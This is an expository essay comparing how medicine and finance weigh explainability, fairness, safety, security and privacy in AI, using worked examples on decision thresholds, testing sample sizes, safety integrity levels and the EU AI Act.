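# How the balance between explainability, fairness, safety and security in AI differs between medicine and finance

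## The goals, their conflicts and three cases to compare

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for artificial intelligence that has certain properties besides performance. A system can be accurate on average and still be impossible to explain, worse for some groups of people than for others, dangerous when it fails, easy to attack, or prone to leaking personal data. Researchers and standards bodies have drawn up many lists of the properties they want, and the lists largely agree. But one system often can't fully achieve all of them, so someone must decide which matter most for its purpose. Hospitals and financial firms tend to decide differently, and people who write rules for AI disagree about how much of that difference is justified.

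### Five goals, and the evidence for them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides convenient definitions in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the agency is now revising. Five of the goals in that document matter most here.

Explainability means that a person can find out how a system reached an output, in terms that person can use. A developer can provide this by choosing an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to follow from inputs to output. Alternatively, the developer can keep an opaque model and use a separate method to explain the output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation.

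Fairness means that the system does not treat some people or groups worse than others without good reason, though what counts as "worse" is debatable. *Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) distinguishes fairness to individuals, which favours the model with the fewest errors overall, from fairness to groups, which favours similar error rates across groups. The model with the fewest errors overall may still have different error rates across groups.

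Safety means that the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under stated conditions. Security means that it keeps out people who would steal, corrupt or disable the system or its data. Privacy means that facts about individuals, including facts that could be inferred from the system's outputs, do not reach people who should not have them. Security and privacy overlap, but a hospital with perfectly secured servers can still breach privacy by releasing a model that reveals whose records it was trained on. Robustness is whether performance holds up when the inputs change. It is mostly a matter of safety when the inputs change by chance, and a matter of security when an attacker changes them.

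Guidelines agree more on the names of these goals than on the boundaries between them. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, compared guidance from NIST, the OECD and the European Commission's expert group on AI, and found nine characteristics common to all three, including these five. But the European group files security under "technical robustness and safety", while NIST keeps safety and security separate. A duty to make a system "safe" may therefore include protecting it from attackers under one list but not under another.

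Assurance, by contrast, is the evidence and checking that give people justified confidence that a system meets its requirements in its intended use. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides it into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Software engineers have a stricter form, the assurance case, which three international standards bodies jointly describe as a set of claims supported by argument and evidence (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2019).

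Assurance may not reflect whether a system has the property being assured. A stroke detector may be safe though nobody has tested it, or may miss strokes despite extensive test reports. The standard test for privacy is a membership inference attack, in which a tester tries to work out whether a given person's record was in the data that trained the model. A successful attack proves a leak, but *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) points out that a failed one proves little, because a stronger attack may exist. Assessment tools can also be flawed. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

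### When a trade-off is real

A system is "dominated" if a team could build another for the same task that does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Nobody has a reason to use a dominated system. The systems a team could build that are not dominated form what economists call the Pareto frontier. A trade-off in the strict sense exists only among these systems, where doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. A team using a dominated system can switch to a design that improves at least one goal without harming the rest.

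In an invented example, a lender has three models that predict whether applicants will repay. Model A is right about 90% of applicants, with a gap of eight percentage points in accuracy between two groups. Model B is right about 88%, with a gap of three points. Model C is right about 87%, with a gap of six. C is a poor design because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap. Choosing between A and B involves a trade-off, since A is more accurate overall but has a larger gap.

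The definition depends on what a team could build, which is limited by its data, its budget and the methods invented so far, so a conflict that looks fundamental may exist only because nobody has found a better method yet. Sanderson and colleagues' catalogue of ten interactions includes several examples. Differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record leaves a clear trace in a model, tends to make models less fair, but specially constructed models can be approximately fair under the same constraint. Making a text classifier robust to swapped words, such as a change of gender, can also make it fairer. Training a model to resist attack tends to lower its accuracy when the dataset is large, but can raise it when the dataset is small, because the training also discourages the model from memorising its examples. Even accuracy and explainability, which people often present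 as a direct trade-off, are "not necessarily mutually exclusive".

Other conflicts remain however well a system is designed. For example, several common definitions of group fairness are provably impossible to satisfy at the same time.

Cresswell, a researcher at Layer 6 AI in Toronto, made the broadest search for conflicts. The review covers five properties: fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty quantification, which is a system's ability to report how sure it is. That makes ten pairs. For each pair Cresswell asked whether methods that improve one property damage the other, and found documented damage in all ten, in both directions for nine of them. (For fairness and explainability, the examples all concern explanations that harm fairness.)

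Fairness can conflict with privacy, because checking whether a lender treats ethnic groups alike usually requires collecting applicants' ethnicity, which privacy rules protect. Security can also conflict with privacy. In an experiment that Cresswell reports, Song and colleagues tested six common defences against maliciously altered inputs, and all six made membership inference attacks more successful. Explainability can conflict with fairness when post-hoc explanations match a model's behaviour more closely for one group than for another. These explanations can also fail to show that a model relies on a sensitive attribute, which makes a discriminatory model appear fair.

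Cresswell found conflicts between every pair of properties, even though the review considered only one main technique per property, and concludes that conflicts are pervasive. That seems a fair inference about how common they are, but it tells a hospital or a bank very little about their size. Cresswell looked for harm and deliberately set positive interactions aside, and many of the conflicts belong to a particular technique and might vanish with another. Cresswell therefore asks theorists for more impossibility results, which would show which goals are irreconcilable. The review also mentions safety only in passing, although it is the first thing a hospital will ask about.

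### Weights and floors

When the trade-off is real, as between models A and B, the lender can settle it with a weight or a floor, and the two behave very differently.

A weight is an exchange rate. The lender decides that one point of gap between the groups is worth *w* points of accuracy, and picks the model with the highest value of

accuracy − *w* × gap.

Model A scores 90 − 8*w* and model B scores 88 − 3*w*, so B wins once *w* is above 0.4. Suppose the lender sets *w* at 1 and picks B, and a vendor then offers model D, which is 95% accurate with the same eight-point gap as A. D scores 87 against B's 85, so the lender switches. The gap goes back to eight points because D's seven-point gain in accuracy outweighs the five-point increase in the gap.

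A floor is a minimum level of one goal, and no gain in another goal can make up for missing it. If the lender rejects any model with a gap above five points, only B remains, however accurate D is. The lender can still use weights to choose among the models that meet the floor.

Floors are sometimes the more principled option, but they have drawbacks. If the two groups are the same size, D is correct for about 91% of the worse-served group and B for only about 86.5%, so this floor leaves the people it was supposed to protect with the less accurate model. The choice of which measure to set a floor on therefore matters a good deal. Several floors together may also rule out every system that anyone can build, in which case the right decision is not to use AI for the task.

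Published guidance tends to mix weights and floors. NIST calls for "balancing" the characteristics of a trustworthy system, which suggests weights, but also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which suggests floors. Cresswell advises developers to rank the goals before they start, so that they know which ones they cannot compromise on, but also allows that benefits to some goals may outweigh small losses to others. Both pieces of advice can be right, but only after somebody has decided which goals get a floor and where to set it. According to NIST, technical analysis can show that a trade-off exists and how large it is, but how to resolve it depends on the values relevant to the context.

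### A brain scan, a loan and a cash forecast

The contexts differ enough that it helps to hold three of them fixed.

A patient arrives at a hospital with slurred speech and has a brain scan. Software marks the scan as a suspected stroke and moves it to the top of the radiologist's list. The radiologist and the stroke team see the output, but the patient, who bears the consequences, usually doesn't and may be too ill to question it. If the software misses a stroke and the staff rely on it, treatment starts late and the patient permanently loses brain tissue. If it raises a false alarm, a specialist spends time on a normal scan while someone else's scan waits.

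A person applies for a consumer loan, and a model estimates the chance of repayment. The lender approves or refuses the loan based on that estimate, sometimes without an employee reviewing the application. The applicant sees the decision and perhaps a short list of reasons. A wrong approval costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay. A wrong refusal may push the applicant into more expensive credit or leave them without the car they needed for work. They can complain or try another lender, so the harm is often reversible, but it is also hard to detect because the lender only sees whether the people it approved repay. Because the same model scores every applicant, a fault that disadvantages a group will affect its members repeatedly.

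A company's treasury department forecasts how much cash will come in and go out over the next few weeks, to decide how much to keep in the bank. The treasurer sees the output and the company bears the loss if it is wrong, although in a company close to insolvency a bad forecast can also mean unpaid wages. If the forecast is too low, money sits idle. If it is too high, the company pays for an overdraft or keeps a supplier waiting. The treasurer can tell from the bank balance within weeks how wrong the forecast was. Fairness is almost irrelevant because the model does not sort people. An explanation is useful for finding mistakes, but nobody outside the company has much claim to one. Security still matters because a rival or a fraudster could use the figures.

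The loan and the forecast belong to the same sector, finance, where a sector is a field with its own regulators and professional rules. But they are different uses, where a use is a particular task with its own users and setting. In most of the ways that matter, the loan looks more like the brain scan than the forecast. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord class both medical diagnosis and loan approval as high-stakes applications, and place music recommendation and route planning at the other end of the scale. Medicine is no more uniform than finance, since a hospital also has a treasurer and forecasts its own cash.

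In *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021) made an early attempt to classify this sort of variation. They scored more than 200 papers on testing and assuring AI, from 1985 to 2021, on ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the paper came with a dataset and whether it dealt with a real-world application. They then proposed organising assurance by goal, branch of AI and domain, meaning the field of application. "Different domains require different tradeoffs", they write, and their example is that trustworthiness matters more in healthcare than in a private firm's revenue estimates. They add that safety is more critical in defence than in education or energy, though power grid operators may disagree.

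The review asserts this about domains but does not test it. Its table of scores omits domain because the reviewed papers reported it inconsistently, and it found that the most successful methods were specific to one branch of AI and one goal. Its definition of assurance also conflicts with the claim, since it requires any intelligent system, in any domain, to be explainable to a layman and fair to its users, which is a demanding standard for a cash forecast.

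Another weakness of the healthcare example is that it changes both the sector and the stakes, so the comparison can't show which of them should change the requirements. Stakes here means how bad an error is, whether anyone can undo it, who bears it and how many people it affects. The loan case helps separate sector from stakes because it is in the same sector as the forecast but shares many of the scan's stakes.

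### The question in dispute

The dispute is over who should write the requirements for an AI system, and whether those requirements should depend on the technology, the sector or the use. Some want a general standard, with one set of requirements for AI in all sectors ("horizontal" in European texts), because they think opaque, biased or insecure models go wrong in much the same ways everywhere. Others want sector standards ("vertical" ones), which would leave medical AI to medical regulators and lending models to bank supervisors. A third group would use common definitions and test methods but set the limits separately for each use, so the loan model and the cash forecast might be tested in the same way but held to different limits.

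## How the cost of an error changes the choice of system and the proof required

The idea that higher stakes call for stronger evidence is older than AI. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a factory inspector should be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

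Rudner thought this applied to all of science, including routine statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of announcing an effect when there is none, and the mathematics doesn't establish that this is the right risk to take.

One objection is that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do about it. Jeffrey (1956) argued this in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, using a batch of polio vaccine as an example. Suppose tests make it very probable that the batch contains no active virus. That might be enough to inoculate a pet monkey but not a child. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine, so a scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will fail either the doctor or the vet. Applying the strictest requirement to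 everybody would still give the vet the wrong answer. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each make their own decision.

Rudner had anticipated this objection. He argued that reporting a probability of 98% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 98%, which also requires enough evidence. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws with no probability attached. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agreed that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument, but repaired it for scientists who advise policy makers. In her view, these scientists cannot avoid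 value judgements in practice.

Jeffrey's and Rudner's arguments both apply to AI. The developer of a stroke detector can do as Jeffrey advised and have the software output a probability, so that each hospital chooses the level that triggers an alert. If the software only outputs "suspected stroke", the developer has made that choice for every hospital that buys it. But even a developer who reports probabilities has to decide how much testing is enough before telling hospitals that an output of 2% means two strokes in a hundred such scans, which is the kind of decision Rudner had in mind.

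### Where to set the alarm

Suppose the probability of a stroke on a given scan is *p*. Call the loss from a false alarm L_FP and the loss from a miss L_FN (for "false positive" and "false negative"), and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the software raises the alarm, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × L_FP. If it stays silent, the expected loss is *p* × L_FN. Raising the alarm is better when the second number is larger, which is when

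*p* > L_FP / (L_FP + L_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same formula for doctors by weighing the benefit of treating a sick patient against the harm of treating a healthy one. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%.

Only the ratio of the losses matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to a stroke. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that losses can be measured in wasted time or the severity of an illness, and that the best action may not be the one that fits the more likely outcome. A bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and a stroke detector with a 2% threshold should flag many scans that are probably normal.

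Elkan also discusses a public dataset of German loan applicants that sets the loss at 5 for lending to someone who defaults and 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid. With those figures, a lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above one in six. Elkan objects that the figures mix money lost with profit forgone, which makes the totals inconsistent. Elkan is right about the totals, but measuring every outcome from the same baseline leaves the threshold at one in six.

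People often find it hard to say how much worse one error is than another, but easier to say at what level of risk they would act. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* uses that level of risk to calculate how much worse they consider one error than the other. For example, a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%, but not if it were lower, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

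Even experts on a single task disagree about how bad one error is compared with another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, which means accepting nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. But when the developers asked clinicians in several countries, the plausible thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a missed cancer counts as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary operation, and at 40% only one and a half times as bad. Much of that range may be legitimate, since patients and health systems differ. Because the judgements vary this much, a standards body can't simply look up how bad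 an error is.

Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, which hides the difference in their costs. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. The third, a health conference, favoured a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, which ignores whether the probabilities themselves are correct. As Van Calster and colleagues note, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its ranking score unchanged, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. The threshold formula works only if the predicted probabilities match the actual risks.

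### When the better model depends on the ratio

The ratio can also change which system a team should buy. In a hypothetical example, an opaque model A and an interpretable model B classify the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are positive.

| | Opaque model A | Interpretable model B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Loss if a miss costs 50 false alarms | 340 | 572 |
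| Loss if a miss costs 5 false alarms | 115 | 122 |
| Loss if the errors cost the same | 95 | 82 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, A is much better. If the two errors are equally bad, B is better, and it is also more accurate. The models tie when 5*r* + 90 = 10*r* + 72, where *r* is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, so A is better only when *r* is above 3.6. That threshold lies inside the range the clinicians gave for ovarian surgery, so two surgeons could agree on every number in the first three rows and reasonably choose different models.

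People can follow B's reasoning, an advantage the table leaves out. In a clinic where one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, B's explanations would have to prevent 232 units of harm per 1,000 cases, or between four and five misses, to make up the gap. B misses ten, so radiologists would have to use the explanations to catch nearly half of them, not counting any they would have caught anyway. At 5 to 1, the ratio in the German loan data, the gap is seven units, and a lender could justify B if its explanations prevented two bad loans per 1,000 applications.

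High stakes increase the harm done when an interpretable model misses cases that a less interpretable one would detect, but they also increase the benefit when its explanations help people catch errors. High stakes therefore don't automatically favour the interpretable model. Which effect is larger depends on what people do with the explanations, and a hospital can measure that.

The comparison holds each model's threshold fixed. A hospital that can adjust the thresholds should compare the models after setting both for a ratio of 50 to 1. B might then catch more strokes but also raise more false alarms. The test also had only 100 positive cases, so chance alone could easily produce a difference between five misses and ten. A hospital that cared about that difference would need a bigger test.

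### How much testing is enough

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If a system fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it gets through *n* independent cases without failing is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. This chance is 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so the tester can rule it out with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

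A stricter limit on the failure rate requires much more testing. Showing that a system fails in at most 5% of cases takes about 60 cases without a failure, while showing that it fails in at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the second figure to about 47,000. Only cases where the failure could have happened count. If one scan in ten shows a stroke, it takes about 300,000 scans to get 30,000 that test whether the system misses strokes.

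Choosing the confidence level also requires the value judgement Rudner described. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, uses 90% confidence, which requires only about 45 runs without a failure to support a 5% limit on the failure rate. At 99% confidence, the same limit would require about 90.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the required confidence from the stakes for tests in which people try to make a language model produce harmful output. Suppose a regulator initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A clean test, meaning one with no harmful output, must then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "acceptable" means half that, this takes 915 clean trials.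 If "unsafe" means a rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes 92,097. High stakes can therefore require more testing both by lowering the failure rate that people will tolerate and by raising the confidence they want.

Small tests provide almost no reassurance about rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in a test the size of one widely used benchmark.

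These figures all assume that the cases are independent, and they rarely are. A hospital's scans come from a few machines, and some patients have several scans. Kaur gives the standard correction for clustering. If cases come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 clean scans count as only about 8,800 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900. Kaur treats this as a rough guide, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less informative.

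A change in the population is worse because more data doesn't fix it. Failures may be concentrated in a kind of patient who was rare in the test but is common in the new hospital. Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the two populations, a clean result in one puts no upper limit on the failure rate in the other. Software updates cause similar trouble. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that test results support a reliability claim only for the version tested, which is awkward for a lender that retrains its model every quarter. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a compromise in which each piece of evidence has an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, so that a change cancels only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether this works in practice.

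Testers can also misuse the upper bound by treating it as an estimate. After 60 clean cases the bound is 5%, but the true failure rate may well be much lower. A hospital that uses 5% to calculate its expected losses could reject a new system in favour of an old one known to fail 4% of the time, even if all its other evidence suggests the new one is better. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative", which means using all the available information in the calculation.

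Some systems need to be so reliable that failure-free operation alone could not demonstrate it in any feasible amount of time, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Combining operation with other kinds of verification can make this feasible, but only if the assessor has good grounds for the confidence in the system that the other evidence is supposed to provide.

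### How engineers turn stakes into grades

Safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, gives a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4 to each safety function, such as shutting down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems*, an industrial supplier's guide, explains that engineers find the required level by estimating how likely an accident is and how bad it would be.

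The table below lists the levels for rarely needed functions, with limits from a glossary by the software company itemis. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure each time the function is needed | Failure-free trials to show this by testing alone |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
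| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Functions that run continuously have failure limits per hour instead, and testing alone cannot realistically show that a system meets the strictest level, SIL 4. Even the most lenient failure rate in SIL 4, 1 in 100 million hours, would take about 34,000 years of failure-free running to demonstrate.

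Each level's numerical limits cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. A software mistake is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. According to itemis, engineers cannot meaningfully give such a mistake a probability, but some reliability researchers disagree and estimate these probabilities from operating records. As a precaution, the standard also attaches requirements for the development process to each level, which get stricter as the level rises. Car makers have a similar scheme. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and whether they can control it. The resulting grade determines how rigorous and how independent the checks must be. Medical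 risk classes and banks' model tiers are also attempts to match scrutiny to risk.

Machine learning fits these schemes badly. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, note that 99% accuracy is considered excellent for AI, while the most critical systems are allowed only about one dangerous failure in a billion hours (114,000 years). If every error were dangerous, 99% accuracy would earn only SIL 1. Traditional standards therefore did not recommend AI for safety-critical work. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) now surveys ways to use it, such as letting AI control a machine while a conventional safety function guards against its mistakes. ISO/IEC is preparing a more detailed follow-up specification, but the part with worked examples was still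 a committee draft in April 2026.

The grade applies to a function in its setting, so one factory can contain functions with different grades. The AI also need not meet the whole system's low limit by itself. A stroke detector that misses 5% of strokes may be acceptable if a radiologist promptly reads every scan, but unacceptable if the radiologist has come to trust it.

### What else counts besides severity

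A single number for the loss from an error leaves out several things people care about, or at least makes them easy to forget. Srivastava asks deployers to record each element of the stakes separately, along with how long the harm would last.

In Srivastava's scheme, an irreversible harm triggers the stricter rules even if it is not severe, and a safeguard does not lower the classification. Car engineers, by contrast, lower a hazard's classification if the driver could avoid the accident. Srivastava's rule is safer when the safeguard is unreliable, such as a tired radiologist, but it gives hospitals less reason to improve their safeguards. Reversibility also depends partly on the organisation. A wrong refusal does less harm at a lender that reviews disputes within two days than at one that takes two months, so under the threshold formula the faster lender could use a lower threshold for refusing.

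The person choosing the threshold tends to count their own losses, so it matters who bears the loss. In the German data, refusing a good applicant costs 1, which is the lender's lost profit. If the refusal also costs the applicant 3, L_FP is 4 and the threshold for refusing rises from 17% to 44%. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower would lower it again. The lender has little commercial reason to count either harm, so there is a case for outside rules on lending. That case is much weaker for the cash forecast, where the company usually pays for its own mistakes.

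Scale turns a small failure rate into a large number of failures. A rate of 1 in 10,000 means one error every few years at a small clinic, but 100 errors in a million scans. Scale can also make failures happen at the same time. Different radiologists make different mistakes, but if 300 hospitals install the same faulty update, they may all start missing the same kind of stroke at once. Most health ministers would fear such simultaneous failures more than scattered ones, even if the expected loss per scan were the same.

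Finally, feedback can be fast or slow. A treasurer can score a daily cash forecast within days and will have about 60 scored forecasts after three months, though these provide less evidence than 60 independent ones because a bad week tends to produce several bad forecasts. A lender waits months or years to see which borrowers default. A missed diagnosis may never come to light if the patient dies of something else or goes to another hospital.

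Acting on an alarm can also destroy the evidence about whether it was right. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a self-driving car that brakes. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been pointless, and investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that incomplete records can mislead even a cautious assessor. In one example, a system makes two false alarms and two misses in 50,000 decisions. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the four errors together are as bad as 102 false alarms. If the log recorded only "four errors", that total could be as low as 4 or as high as 200.

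Fast feedback can replace some of the testing before launch. Salako and Muhammad describe a method in which a self-driving fleet starts small and expands as it builds a record of safe operation, which limits the early risk while confidence grows. A treasurer can get this kind of feedback cheaply by running a new forecast beside the old one for a few months. A hospital can get it only by paying for follow-up that finds strokes that both the software and the radiologist missed. Until it does, most of its proof has to come before the software is used on patients.

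## The case for one general standard

The threshold formula and the 3/*n* rule work the same way for a brain scan, a loan and a cash forecast; only the numbers change. People who want one general standard for AI similarly think the law can impose the same duties on every sector, even if each sector complies differently.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious attempt at one general standard. In spring 2026, European lawmakers considered leaving AI in medical devices, toys, machinery and other products to the laws for each sector, and the Act's supporters had to explain what a general law was for. Consumer and children's rights groups did so in BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Testing companies such as DEKRA joined the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in another open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026). CPME, the European doctors'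 association, also published an *Open joint letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so the general law had supporters in medicine too.

### Rights that follow the person

A woman has the same right not to be treated worse because of her ethnicity when she has a brain scan as when she applies for a car loan. BEUC and its co-signatories therefore want the same safeguards for AI systems "regardless of the sector in which they operate".

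The European Commission's *AI Act* page adds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone. The Commission's examples are a job application and a claim for public benefits, but a loan applicant has the same problem. The Commission concludes that existing law provides some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring".

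This is a good reason to protect people's rights in every sector, but a weaker reason to impose identical requirements, because protecting the same right can require different measures in a clinic and a bank. The argument also doesn't apply to the cash forecast.

### The same faults in different products

TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) makes the technical case for a general standard. AI depends heavily on its training data, often behaves unpredictably, and can get worse as conditions change (drift). According to the lab, these traits cause the same problems everywhere, including biased results, users who trust the output too much, and new openings for attackers. For example, badly chosen training data can cause harm in a medical device, a lift or a toy.

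A stroke detector trained mostly on scans from one make of scanner may do worse when the hospital buys a different make. A credit model trained on data from a boom may do worse in a recession, and a cash forecast may fail when a large customer starts paying late. In all three cases the new inputs differ from the earlier ones, and a team can check for that with much the same statistics.

Different sectors may also be using the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments of the most advanced AI depend on three suppliers. A defect at one supplier could affect hospitals and banks at the same time, and a bank supervisor would see only the damage to banks. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but a shared failure of this kind is plausible.

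TÜV AI.Lab's paper shows that faults can recur across sectors, but it gives no figures on incidents, so it doesn't show how often they do. Faults with the same cause may also need different remedies, since a treasurer will notice drift much sooner than a hospital will.

### Too few people who can test AI

Few people have the skills to test AI. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reports that consultations on the Act found delays in appointing the organisations meant to assess high-risk systems. Twelve sector regimes would compete for the same small group of experts. Much of their knowledge carries over between sectors, since someone who can correct a sample size for clustered brain scans can do the same for clustered loans.

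Five TÜV testing companies pooled their efforts in 2023 by founding TÜV AI.Lab to develop measurable criteria and test methods for AI. For similar reasons, the European Commission's *Digital package* puts AI on very large online platforms under a single supervisor, the Commission's AI Office.

But the five companies pooled their expertise without a single legal standard, and their methods could serve twelve sector laws as well as one general law. Some of the scarcest knowledge doesn't carry over between sectors. For example, it takes a radiologist to say whether a scan shows a stroke. Testing companies also earn money from assessments, so their enthusiasm for a law that requires more assessments is weak evidence that the law is needed.

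### What sector laws leave out

TÜV AI.Lab also looked for AI-specific requirements in the EU's rules for twelve groups of products and found them only in the rules for machinery. Those requirements cover only autonomous mobile machines and machines whose behaviour keeps evolving. They don't cover stationary machines whose AI finished learning before they were sold, which the lab considers the more important case in practice. The new toy regulation deliberately leaves AI to the AI Act.

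The lab estimates that if lawmakers took all these products out of the Act, replacement rules would apply in the early to mid-2030s at the earliest, leaving a gap of five to ten years. *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* adds that companies would then face different standards, timetables and test procedures in each sector.

EAIF (2025), which speaks for AI start-ups, warns that adding general rules to existing sector laws could mean preparing the same documents twice. BEUC and its co-signatories reply that there is "no duplication to streamline because there is no equivalence to begin with".

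That reply is too strong, because the lab counted laws that mention AI, and a law can protect people from bad AI without mentioning it. The EU's medical device regulation, for example, has general requirements for software design, risk management and performance that a stroke detector has to meet. The testing companies have a better argument when they point out that these requirements leave out robustness, data governance and transparency. The count also doesn't show whether banking law has gaps, because all twelve groups of rules concern products.

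In the end, lawmakers kept medical devices in the Act and moved machinery out, as BEUC's *AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection* (2026) reports. They also accepted that some duplication exists. A new clause, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit a duty under the Act where a product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which duties and systems this covers.

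### What the general standards require

The Act's main technical requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, apply to high-risk systems. These include the loan model and normally the stroke detector, but not the cash forecast. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Under the Act, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, is the deployer.

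| Article | What the Act requires | Process or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | Mostly process, but the remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
| 10. Data | Examine the data for bias and gaps, and use data that represent the people concerned well enough | Both, with no figure |
| 11. Documentation | Describe the design, the testing and the results before sale | Process |
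| 12. Logs | Build in automatic recording of events | A technical feature |
| 13. Information for deployers | Supply instructions that give the system's purpose, accuracy and limits | Process |
| 14. Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | A technical feature |
| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each | Outcome, with no figure |

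A provider could satisfy Articles 11 to 13 of the EU AI Act with a stroke detector that missed half of all strokes, as long as it documented, logged and disclosed the fact. Articles 9 and 15 should keep such a product off the market, but that depends on how regulators interpret "acceptable" risk and an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, contains only process requirements for managing AI. An organisation must write a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify the organisation, but the certificate doesn't guarantee the quality of any particular model. Two certified lenders could wrongly refuse very different numbers of applicants. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*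 (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) accurately calls the standard a "high-level specification".

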